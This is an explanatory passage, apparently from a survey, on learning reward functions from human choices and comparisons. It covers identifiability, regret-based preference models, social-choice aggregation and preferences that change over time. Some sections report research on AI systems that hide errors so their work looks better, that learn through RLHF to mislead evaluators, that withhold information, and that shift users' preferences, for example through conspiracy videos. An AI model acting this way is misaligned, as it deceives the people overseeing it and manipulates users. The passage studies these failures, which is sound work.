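Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should assume too many options rather than too few, since this makes the worst case less likely. Assuming too many can still cause harm. In the peanuts example, the robot's mistake was to include a packet that the shopper never saw. The grids were also small, and in most tests the researchers drew the sets of options at random instead of basing them on what people overlook.

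Comparisons avoid much of the problem, because the options are the two clips the machine showed. With demonstrations, the designer has to guess what else the person could have done. A wrong guess is easy to detect only when the person does something the guess left out. Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot then stop relying on its model and fall back on a safe policy.

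## What choices cannot settle about the reward behind them

A machine with the right model of how a person chooses and unlimited answers from them might still be unable to work out their reward function, because two different reward functions can lead to exactly the same choices. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which differences between reward functions each kind of evidence can reveal. They also point out that a difference matters only if it changes what the machine would do.

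### Differences that comparisons miss

Suppose an engineer gives the coffee robot an extra point for every square it moves towards the desk and takes a point away for every square it moves back. Every complete run from the coffee machine to the desk then gains 4 points, whichever route the robot takes. The fast run's return rises from 3 to 7 and the slow run's from 1 to 5, so the gap is still 2. Someone who compares complete runs by the noisy-choice rule will therefore choose with the same probabilities under both reward functions.

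Researchers call this kind of change potential shaping. It adds

γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′. Here Φ gives every situation a number, with zero for situations where the task is over. In the example, Φ is minus the distance to the desk. The additions cancel along the way, so two complete runs from the same start always gain the same amount. The change is harmless, because it never affects which policy is best.

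Comparisons of short clips can distinguish the original reward function from the one with the extra points. After two steps, the fast robot has delivered the coffee and the slow one is halfway. The returns of these clips are 3 and −2 under the original reward function, and 7 and 0 with the extra points. The extra points widen the gap from 5 to 7, so the person should err slightly less often. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a person follows the noisy-choice rule with a known β, unlimited comparisons of clips of any length are enough to recover the reward for everything that can happen in the environment.

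The proof relies on comparisons that people rarely make, such as a single step against an empty clip. If all clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes no answer, yet Knox and colleagues show that it can reverse the task. Suppose every step of the coffee robot earns 2 extra points. Each step now gains 1 point instead of losing 1, so the robot earns more by driving around forever than by delivering the coffee. The person's answers stay the same, because every two-step clip gains the same 4 points. In grid worlds where the run ends at the goal, Knox and colleagues found that learning from summed rewards failed catastrophically unless they dealt with this problem. One remedy is to give every run the same length, as Christiano's team did. Another is to let clips continue past the end of the task, with zero reward for each further step.

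A person who never makes mistakes can reveal less than one who does. Suppose the coffee robot could take a shortcut that goes well half the time and badly the other half. Compared with the usual route, a lucky run is worth 11 more and an unlucky run 10 less, so the shortcut is worth taking. If a lucky run were worth only 9 more, it wouldn't be. In both cases, a faultless judge ranks the lucky run first, the usual run second and the unlucky run last, so these choices don't show whether the shortcut is worth taking. A judge with β = 0.1 prefers the usual run to the unlucky one about 73% of the time, and prefers the lucky run to the usual one about 75% of the time if it is worth 11 more, but only 71% if it is worth 9 more. The machine can therefore infer which gap is larger from how often the judge makes each choice, even without the value of β.

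The machine would need thousands of answers about the same few runs to get this information from people's errors, and the errors would have to follow the noisy-choice rule exactly. Skalse and colleagues warn that many other patterns of error don't carry the information. Apart from such cases, they find that most of the remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the machine stays in the environment where it learned.

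Moving the robot to a new environment is riskier, especially if it learned from demonstrations. Suppose going fast spills the coffee half the time. Alice may value a dry arrival at 4 and a spill at −2, or she may value both at 1. Either way, going fast is worth 1 on average, so she goes slowly if that is worth 2. If somebody then puts a lid on the cup to prevent spills, going fast is worth 4 under the first reward function and the robot should hurry, but under the second it should still go slowly. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment works differently from the old one, a reward function learned from demonstrations can be wrong by any amount.

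Comparing a run without a spill to one with a spill would have revealed the difference immediately, but comparisons can't reveal the value of events that were impossible in the environment where the machine learned. Combining sources of evidence helps when each reveals something the others miss. Most sources have similar gaps within a single environment, so observing people in several environments may help more.

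### Wants or errors

These results assume that the machine already knows how people's choices depend on their wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider a machine that must learn this too. They use the term "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into a policy, including all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The machine observes only the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward function.

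Suppose Alice always walks slowly when she carries a full cup of coffee.

| What Alice wants | How she decides | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| To keep the coffee in the cup (R) | She does what serves her wants best | Carrying the cup carefully |
| To spill the coffee (−R) | She does what serves her wants worst | Spilling it |
| Nothing in particular (0) | She walks slowly out of habit, whatever she wants | Nothing |

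All three accounts predict that Alice walks slowly. Watching her in other situations doesn't help, because someone who wants the opposite of what the first Alice wants, and always acts against her own wants, will behave the same way everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward function can fit any behaviour, since it can be paired with a planner that ignores it. So if a robot assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever policy it chooses, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its regret at least half the worst possible.

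The noisy-choice rule contains the same ambiguity. Its probabilities depend only on β multiplied by the return, so reversing the sign of both leaves them unchanged. A machine that had to learn β from Alice's choices couldn't tell whether she usually picks the better option or the worse one. Programmers avoid this by requiring β to be positive, which is a sensible assumption about people but one that the choices can't confirm.

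### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several explanations fit the same facts, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, the explanation that Alice wants to spill her coffee is about as simple as the explanation that she wants to keep it, because its program needs only two extra minus signs.

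The Alice who acts from habit may be simpler than the other two. Any complete explanation has to reproduce what Alice does, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program that produces her behaviour. The program for the Alice who acts from habit contains her behaviour, a reward of zero, and almost nothing else. The program for an Alice who gets a point for each thing she does, because she does it, is nearly as short.

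The true explanation is probably longer, because it also has to state where Alice goes wrong and by how much. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A good account of people's wants would have to cover many such details and decide which of them count as mistakes. Cultures differ on that question, and one person may answer it differently at different times. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture. The proofs about the simple but wrong explanations assume a reasonable programming language, since in a strange enough language any explanation could be the shortest. Measuring running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem.

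The best reply is that nobody has to start from behaviour alone. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", which they didn't learn from observation, and hope that a small set of these would let a machine learn the rest. For example, a designer could assume that people get what they want more often than they would by chance, which would rule out the hypothesis that Alice wants to spill her coffee.

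Once some assumptions are in place, other evidence becomes useful. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one pair of cards can beat her hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favor her. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are opposites in this hand. Someone who could see how Alice decides might find that she calculates the odds from the cards, which would suggest that she wants the money, but they would first have to know what each part of her reasoning represents. Watching her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards would also help, if we assume that she then does what she wants.

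A designer therefore can't rely on more data to correct a wrong human model, because the wrong model may already fit the data perfectly.

### Judging a clip by where it leads

A common assumption in models of human choice is that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. Suppose a robot is three squares from the desk, moves one square per step, and loses 1 point for each step. In one clip, it takes two steps towards the desk and ends right beside it. In another, it takes two steps away from it. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so a model based on this assumption predicts that people are equally likely to choose either, although almost anyone would choose the first.

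The regret model described earlier takes account of where a clip begins and ends. Let V be the best return the robot can still get from a given square. When chance plays no part, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)]

With 5 points for delivering the coffee, V is 2 at the start, 4 beside the desk, and 0 five squares away. The first clip has a regret of 2 − (−2 + 4) = 0, and the second has a regret of 2 − (−2 + 0) = 4. If people follow the noisy-choice rule with β = 1 but judge the clips by regret, they choose the first clip about 98% of the time.

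Knox and colleagues compare two cars. One is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and the other has just escaped a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher sum of rewards, because only the scrape has been penalised so far. When outcomes depend partly on luck, the regret model assumes that people judge the decision rather than the result, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins.

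To test the two models, the researchers taught people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars in the game, hitting a sheep cost 50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. The participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game or seemed inattentive, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

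The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for summed rewards and 0.69 for guessing, so the regret model typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for summed rewards. The difference is small, but it affected what the machine learned. Assuming regret led to a near-optimal policy more often with about 90 answers or fewer, though both assumptions always did with about 180 or more. The researchers had chosen some of the pairs specifically to help the summed-reward model, which, without those pairs, had learned policies worse than random driving.

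### Why the wrong assumption often works

If people judge by regret, it is surprising that Christiano's method works so well. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. Regret also adds up over the steps of a clip, with each step contributing the return lost by not taking the best action. So when a program fits a function whose sums predict people's answers, it ends up estimating the negative of this loss, called the optimal advantage, and treats it as a reward.

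In the desk example, a step towards the desk has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. A robot that maximises the sum of these advantages still goes to the desk. It can even learn faster than with the true reward, because the advantage immediately shows whether a step was good, while the true reward is −1 for a step in either direction. This may partly explain why the Enduro machine learned so well from contractors who rewarded progress.

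Using the estimates as a reward can cause problems when they are all off by a constant. If they are all 1.1 too high, a step towards the desk counts as 1.1 and a step away as −0.9. Each trip back and forth then gains 0.2, so the robot can shuttle forever without delivering the coffee. If every loop loses points instead, the robot will try to end the task, even when it should keep going. In 75 of 1,080 simulated runs across 90 small grid worlds, using the estimates as a reward led to different results from simply taking the action with the highest estimate. Whether the best loop gained or lost points correctly predicted which method would do better in 73 of those 75 runs. Letting clips continue past the end of the task reduced the error in the estimates' level but did not eliminate it.

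The sequel also reinterprets the training of chatbots. RLHF usually trains a chatbot on the scores of single replies, which would be hard to justify if a score measured only a reply's immediate value. If raters judge by regret, though, the score already includes how the reply affects what comes later, so the chatbot should choose the reply with the highest score. The training is the same under both interpretations, but the second is correct only if raters think ahead to the rest of the conversation. The 2023 experiments couldn't test this because they used only simulated answers.

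### Teaching people to fit the model

Designers usually try to make the human model fit people better, but Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's answers fit the model. They used the delivery game again and first taught everyone its rewards. Some participants then saw each clip's summed reward or regret on the screen, while others learned to calculate one of these numbers themselves. A third group had no special training, but instead of "Which path do you prefer?" they were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

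| What the researchers did | People per group | Did answers move towards summed reward? | Did answers move towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the number for each clip | 39 to 43 | yes | yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | yes | yes |
| Taught it in one game and tested people in another | 10 | yes | no |
| Changed the question | 9 | slightly | not clearly |

Designers can show people the numbers only if they already know the reward function, so in practice they could use only the other methods. When people applied their training to a new game, in which a spaceship flies to Earth, those who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating and following the method. Their answers also had less room to change, because untrained people already judged more by regret than by summed reward.

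Most of these changes also helped the machine learn a better reward function. The exception was training people to use summed rewards within the same game, which made the results worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to gaps in what can be learned from summed rewards.

Changing the question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game where tunnels took the van to a random place, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the van ended up. The answers instead moved significantly towards regret, which is based on the decision to enter a tunnel rather than on where the van came out.

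The groups were small, and the researchers had given participants the reward function, so they could check whether people expressed it more clearly. With people's own wants, nobody could check whether training had made their answers clearer or had changed what they were trying to say. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which raters adjusted their answers, and sometimes overrode their own judgement, because they believed a machine would learn from them. They also draw on work by D'Alonzo and colleagues (2026) that treats collecting preferences as a form of survey design. They suggest deliberately asking people to judge both outcomes and decisions, since a person can think that winning the lottery is better than losing and still think that buying a ticket was a mistake.

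### Judging with only part of the picture

So far, the person has seen what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a person who sees only part of it and has to guess the rest. In the paper's example, an AI assistant installs software and the person reads a log of its messages. The assistant can install a package normally, install it with a command that hides error messages, or skip it. If the log doesn't mention the package, the person can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure.

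Suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 6 and a failure with a visible error is worth −3. A hidden failure is worse, at −5, because nobody knows that anything needs fixing. Skipping the package is worth 0. When the log shows nothing about the installation, the person thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value as the person sees it |
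|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Skips the package | 0 | −1 |

A reward model fitted to this person's comparisons will rate hiding errors highest, even though the person answered as sensibly as they could. The assistant would show errors only if the person believed at least 60% of silent logs hid a failure.

Suspicion causes a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the assistant adds a detailed log that the person would rather not read. If the person suspects that silence means the assistant skipped the job, the assistant learns to produce the log every time. Lang and colleagues compare this to a student who spends the whole weekly meeting with an adviser proving how much work they did, leaving no time to plan what to do next.

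They call the first behaviour deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that a policy that looks best to the person but isn't truly best must show at least one of these, compared with a truly best policy that looks worse. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the person sees. It covers DPO as well as RLHF, since both fit the same judgements.

### Approval without correctness

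People can also miss what matters in an answer they see in full if they can't check it properly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measures the gap between correctness and human approval on two tasks, answering questions and writing programs. Training on the usual imperfect reward led models to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong.

The researchers then replaced that reward with a perfect one, rewarding a model only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness increased, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. For the questions, this reward did not encourage better explanations, so they were usually unconvincing and led evaluators to answer "unsure". Someone who judged the models by approval alone could therefore have missed the improvement in correctness.

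A perfect reward is available only when a program can check the result. For other tasks, Lang and colleagues ask whether it would help to model what the person can see and what they believe about what they can't see. In simulations of their two software examples, with different levels of suspicion, the standard method found the best policy in none of the four cases. A method that knew the simulated person's beliefs found it in three.

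The remaining failure shows why even a perfect model of the judge may not be enough. When an installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so the person's answers determine only an average value for the two kinds of success. A reward function that gives a huge reward to success with errors hidden fits those answers as well as the true one does. The same ambiguity was present in one of the three successful cases, and the researchers attributed that success to luck. In the example with the long log, by contrast, the answers contain enough information to recover the value of every run, apart from a constant.

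When there is no such ambiguity, Lang and colleagues prove that a small error in the model of the person's beliefs leads to only a small error in the inferred return. But a designer would still have to find out what each person believes. Other remedies remove this need by making the hidden part visible. The designer could combine many quick judgements of the log with a few more laborious ones of everything the assistant did, or let the person question the assistant, though nobody yet knows how to ensure that a machine's answers reflect the information it has.

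### Helpful machines that withhold information

In an assistance game, the machine's payoff is the person's true reward, not their approval, so it gains nothing from looking better than it is. But Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, find that it may still have reasons to withhold information. They define interference as choosing an action that gives the person less information about the world than another available action with the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward.

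One reason a robot might interfere with what a person sees is to send a message. Suppose a kitchen robot knows that the oven is broken but can't speak, and can only control whether Alice sees a display of the room temperature. If they have agreed that a blank display means a broken oven, the robot should blank it, because Alice needs to know about the oven more than she needs to know the temperature. This can happen even when both follow the best possible plan. The single act of blanking the display hides the temperature, but the robot's policy as a whole is informative because Alice can learn from the blank display that the oven is broken. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always at least one best plan in which the overall policy doesn't interfere, although it may require Alice to follow a code that no real person would think of.

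The robot may also withhold information to find out what Alice wants. Say she is choosing between a fresh apple pie and a stale cherry pie. If she can see which is fresh, she takes the apple pie whichever fruit she prefers, and the robot learns nothing about her taste. If the robot covers the freshness labels, Alice may end up with one stale pie, but her choice shows which fruit she prefers, and the robot can use this for every later pie. The robot loses this reason to cover the labels if Alice can tell it which fruit she prefers, or if she already chooses with the robot's learning in mind.

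The third reason comes from human error. Suppose apple pie is worth 9 more to Alice than cherry pie if the apples are fresh and 1 more if they are old, and both are equally likely. She should choose apple either way. If she follows the noisy-choice rule with β = 1 and knows the apples are old, she picks cherry by mistake about 27% of the time. Averaged over fresh and old apples, her error rate is about 13%. If she doesn't know how old they are, apple pie is worth 5 more on average, and she errs less than 1% of the time. The robot therefore does better by not telling her. This reason for secrecy depends on the noisy-choice rule. A real person might find the choice no harder after learning about the apples.

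Emmons and colleagues call the robot's behavior interference rather than deception because a person who knows the robot's policy can still form accurate beliefs. That person is less certain about the world but knows how uncertain to be. Someone who doesn't know the policy may think a blank display is faulty. In their experiments, the robot had a stronger incentive to interfere when it had more private information to pass on, even though interfering destroyed other useful information. A designer can weaken that incentive by giving the robot a direct way to communicate its private information to the person.

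## Many people, changing wants and the limits of preference as a target

All four approaches assume there is one set of wants to learn and that it stays the same during learning. But a chatbot learns from many people who disagree, and people's wants change, sometimes because of the machine. Researchers also dispute whether preferences are the right target for a machine.

### A reward model as a voting rule

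*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's comparisons but isn't given to the reward model, such as who made each choice or which instructions they were following.

Suppose a chatbot can give a blunt answer or a neutral one. The blunt answer is worth 1 to 60% of people, who find it refreshing, and −5 to the other 40%, who find it hurtful. The neutral answer is worth 0 to everyone. If people always pick what is better for them, the blunt answer wins 60% of the comparisons, and the reward model scores it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But its average value is

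0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−5) = −1.4

so the chatbot learns to give the answer that leaves people worse off on average. Under the noisy-choice rule, the 40% look like people who slightly prefer the blunt answer and pressed the wrong key.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot that learns from its users whether to mention Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Most users come from richer families and would rather read something else, so the chatbot mentions the grants less. The poorer students lose much more from this than the majority gains.

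With more than two answers, the scores follow the Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda put forward in the 18th century:

Borda(a) = the average, over the other answers b, of the share of people who prefer a to b

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model ranks answers in this order if it has unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and can give each answer any score. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. Training adjusts each answer's score until the share of comparisons the model expects it to win equals the share it actually wins. The expected share rises with the score, so an answer that wins a larger share must have a higher score.

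The Borda count explains why B came out ahead of A in Xing's example, although most people preferred A. A wins 60% of its comparisons on average, while B wins 64% because it often beats C. The result also depends on which other answers the chatbot produces. Without C, A would come first. Adding a near-copy of C raises B's average to 72% and leaves A's at 60%, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, though a designer then has to define how similar answers must be to count as close.

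Raters can also gain by lying. Someone who wants answer A to win, and sees B as its rival, can help A by claiming that C is better than B. A reward model that has to generalise to new answers may also rank an answer above one that every rater prefers. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this can happen when the model scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that every objective for learning from preferences amounts to a voting rule, so developers can't avoid choosing one. Many developers first reduce the raters' choices on each pair to a majority vote, which is also a voting rule and erases the difference between a 51% majority and a 99% majority.

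### How much strength of feeling gets lost

The Borda count and the average value rank answers the same way when people's disagreements look like random noise with the same spread for every answer. The rankings differ when a few people care a great deal about one answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, even with an unlimited number of them. They don't think this is always bad, since a system that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

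Human error helps here, as it does with a single judge. Suppose everyone in the example follows the noisy-choice rule with β = 1. The people who mildly like the blunt answer choose the neutral one by mistake 27% of the time, while the people it hurts almost never make a mistake. The blunt answer therefore wins only 44% of comparisons, and the reward model ranks the two answers correctly. Once β rises above about 1.6, the blunt answer wins a majority again.

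Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much a method can lose by not seeing how strongly people feel. They define a method's distortion as the best possible average value divided by the average value the method achieves, for the population it serves worst. Values run from 0 to 1, and people follow the noisy-choice rule, each with their own reward function. If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

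(β/2) · (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

This is about 1.1 for β = 1 and 2.5 for β = 5. So when β = 5, every method has some population for which it achieves at most about 40% of the best possible average.

For RLHF and DPO, the distortion is at least about β when β is large, which is about twice the minimum. If training also has to keep the model close to its starting point, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. Nash learning from human feedback stays at about the minimum in both cases. Instead of scoring answers, it looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other policy. If most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, any ranking must contradict at least one of these majority preferences, whereas this policy mixes the three answers.

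These are worst cases, so a method with a better guarantee doesn't always give a better result. When people choose without error, for example, Nash learning also picks the blunt answer, because 60% prefer it.

Asking each person more questions would help. If a population splits evenly on one question, either nobody cares or two camps care a great deal, and one answer per person can't show which. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough to tell such populations apart under fairly mild conditions. How long people take to answer can also show how strongly they feel.

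### A range of values instead of one score

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model should give each answer a range of values. In one version, it estimates an average μ and a spread σ for each answer, and predicts

P(a rater picks A) = Φ( [μ(A) − μ(B)] / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )

where Φ is the same bell-curve function as in Wilson's model. A large σ warns the developer that people judge this answer by different standards. The spread doesn't shrink to nothing as more comparisons come in, because it represents disagreement and not a lack of data.

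They tested the method on two batches of comparisons that Anthropic had collected. Raters had picked the more helpful answer in one batch and the less harmful answer in the other, and the reward model had no information about which batch a comparison came from. The researchers then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards.

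| Reward model | Comparisons used | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score | harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of values, judged by the average | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of values, judged by the lowest 1% | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The method reduced jailbreaks only when it scored each answer by the bottom of its range, which penalises an answer that is helpful by one standard and harmful by the other. It also detected that the data mixed two standards. In the version with μ and σ, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in value in the helpfulness batch and 77% in the harmlessness batch, but only 53% in the two combined.

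The method can't recover information that the comparisons never contained. In the blunt-answer case, the same 60% would prefer the blunt answer if it were only 0.1 worse for the others, so comparing the two answers doesn't show how far down the range should reach. Judging by the lowest 1% also gives small groups something close to a veto, which suits dangerous requests better than matters of taste.

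### A reward function for each person

If a chatbot knew each user's reward function, it could give the blunt answer to the 60% and the neutral one to the 40%. The average value would be 0.6, higher than with either answer alone.

Few people will make enough comparisons to train a reward model of their own, so several recent methods, which *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) surveys, build everyone's reward from a few shared parts. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses the form

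reward for a person = w₁·V₁ + w₂·V₂ + …

where V₁, V₂ and so on are reward functions that everybody shares, and the weights, which add up to 1, belong to the person. If V₁ rewards candour and V₂ rewards tact, the program has to find only one number for each new user. The paper then treats the personal reward models as potential members of a simulated jury, which it updates over time.

Other methods choose which questions to ask each user. Variational Preference Learning, one of the methods surveyed in *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), has used such questions to adapt policies only in simulated control tasks. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) addresses the harder case in which the developer doesn't know who made any of the comparisons. *MixDPO* (2026) notes that methods for diverse preferences generally assume that everyone expresses their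 preferences with the same strength.

Personal reward functions also don't help when one decision affects several people, such as members of a household sharing one pie. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends assistance games to a robot that serves several people and maximises the sum of their payoffs. Each person may then want to mislead the robot to get a decision they prefer. In the version the paper analyses, people first choose for themselves while the robot watches, and then the robot acts for everyone. To mislead the robot, a person has to choose something they like less, which makes lying less attractive.

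In a second *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* paper, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that people reveal their true preferences through their work if that work earns them a large enough share of the total reward. If Alice bakes nine pies for herself and the robot then bakes one for the household, she would have to spoil nine pies to mislead the robot about one. The result is less reassuring when a capable machine does most of the work. Adding up payoffs also requires a common scale for Alice's enjoyment and Bob's, and their choices don't supply one.

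### Wants that the machine can change

In CIRL, θ is fixed before the game begins. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the machine's own actions can change the person's reward function. The machine then needs a rule for which version of the person should judge what it does.

In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy videos. Bob doesn't want them, but if he watches them he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Say a day of videos is worth −100 by his original wants and +100 by his new ones, and a day without them is worth 0 by either. If he watches for three days, he judges the first day by his original wants and the next two by his new ones, because the first day's videos change his mind.

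| Whose judgement counts | Value of three days of videos | What the machine may do |
|---|---|---|
| Bob before | −300 | show none, and ignore any later change of mind |
| Bob on each day | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | convert him, if he will be pleased for long enough |
| Bob after | +300 | convert him by any means that leave him content |
| Bob on reflection | −300 or +300 | whatever the wants that somebody has picked as the right ones support |
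| Every version of Bob | −300 and +300 | only what no version finds worse than doing nothing |

Judging by Bob's original wants looks safest only because he didn't believe the conspiracy theories at the start. If he already believes them when the machine learns his wants, then by the same standard it should keep showing him the videos, and try to restore his belief if he begins to doubt. The standard also doesn't guarantee that his wants stay the same. Carroll and colleagues borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A machine that serves his original ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

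Judging by Bob's wants afterwards has some appeal, since people often understand things better in hindsight. But this standard ignores his earlier objection, so the machine is free to change his wants. A single day of videos is then enough to make conversion worthwhile.

A machine might instead act on the wants a person would have after careful thought, so it could refuse Bob the videos he now asks for if he would then reject them. But somebody has to decide which wants those are, and that can't be settled from the numbers. They would be the same for someone who hates their first opera and comes to love the second, an influence most people would consider good. Carroll and colleagues therefore also consider a machine that acts only when no version of the person would prefer that it had done nothing. This machine never harms any version of the person by that version's own standards, but it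 can't do anything in Bob's case, and it couldn't take him to the opera either.

They argue that developers already use these standards without having chosen them. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time score each day by what the user wants that day. A reward model that a developer fits once and then optimises over long conversations keeps scoring by what people wanted at the start. Ordinary RLHF comes closest to scoring by what people want afterwards, because raters compare answers they have already read, so training can reward a chatbot for flattering them or sounding authoritative.

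Having the machine plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives. The videos would take three days to become worthwhile under the daily standard, so a machine that looked only one day ahead would leave Bob alone. But it would still choose clickbait, which pleases people today and loses their trust tomorrow. All eight standards that Carroll and colleagues compared either allowed influence that people may not want or were too cautious to be of much use. Their examples are tiny. They also assumed that the machine knows every version of the person perfectly, which makes their conclusion stronger, because with real people the machine would also have to learn how their wants change.

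In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell, who co-wrote the paper, also lists changing preferences among the open problems of the new approach, along with how to weigh one person's interests against another's.

### The values and reasons behind a preference

On some accounts, a machine could know what everybody prefers at every moment and still have the wrong goal. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to what they call the preferentist approach, which treats preferences as an adequate stand-in for human values and holds that both rational people and well-designed machines should maximise the satisfaction of preferences.

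Their first complaint is that a preference only ranks one option above another. Two people may both prefer the slow coffee run, one to avoid spills and the other to avoid noise, but only the second still prefers it once the cup has a lid. To predict what people will want in a new situation, a machine has to know their reasons. People also often have no ready-made preference to report, and work one out from their values when asked.

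Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that a reward function with separate terms for spills and noise is a start, since it would tell the two people apart. But it still adds the terms up, which assumes that people can always trade one value against another. Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may find neither option better and yet not find them equal. If they were equal, an extra hundred dollars on one side would settle the choice, and it probably wouldn't. A reward function has to score the two options equally or score one higher, and a machine that maximises it may then steer the person towards a life they hadn't chosen.

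Some values are also hard to write as features of a situation. To judge whether an act was helpful, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do. Whether an act keeps a promise depends on what somebody said earlier, and a reward for the present situation leaves that out unless the designer builds it in.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a human decision in three steps. People evaluate the options by each of their values, weigh those values against each other as far as they can, and then decide. They propose a different target for machines, which is to follow the norms that suit the machine's role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should act as a good assistant would, helping with hard choices without pretending to know the answer, letting people's values develop without manipulating them, and refusing to harm others. The people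 affected by a system should negotiate its norms, since they are more likely to agree on rules of conduct than on a single ranking of everything that could happen.

They think RLHF already works this way to some extent. Its raters judge how helpful, truthful or harmless an answer is, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT, rather than reporting what they want for themselves. Their comparisons serve as evidence about those standards.

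This is a fair description of current practice, but it doesn't solve the earlier problems. People disagree about what is harmful as well as what is pleasant, so somebody still has to combine their judgements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest giving more weight to the people a harm would affect most, or giving a veto to those with a special claim. Where people can't agree, they propose that a machine follow norms people would hypothetically agree on, or that each group run its own system if this does little harm to others. To work out what people would hypothetically agree on, a machine would need a model of people at least as good as the ones earlier methods lacked.

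The criticism hasn't changed the usual methods much. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) repeats the case against treating preferences as values and reports that developers still train language models as if preferences were uniform and unchanging.

### If preferences include everything

Russell could reply with his own definition from *Human Compatible*, where he writes that preferences "cover everything you might care about, arbitrarily far into the future". Under this definition, wanting to keep a promise is a preference, and so is caring about fairness or a stranger's child. The critics would then be objecting to a narrower meaning of the word than Russell intended.

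Russell also proposes a way to handle disagreement, which Gardels quotes in *Human-Compatible AI*, an article in the magazine *Noema*. Machines would learn a separate model for each person of which life that person would prefer, and would treat the models' predictions as uncertain. A machine that maximised the sum of everyone's utilities would then respect different cultures automatically, because it would follow a group's wants when an action affected only that group. Where groups conflict, somebody has to make trade-offs, and Russell points out that this is also true when the United Nations decides.

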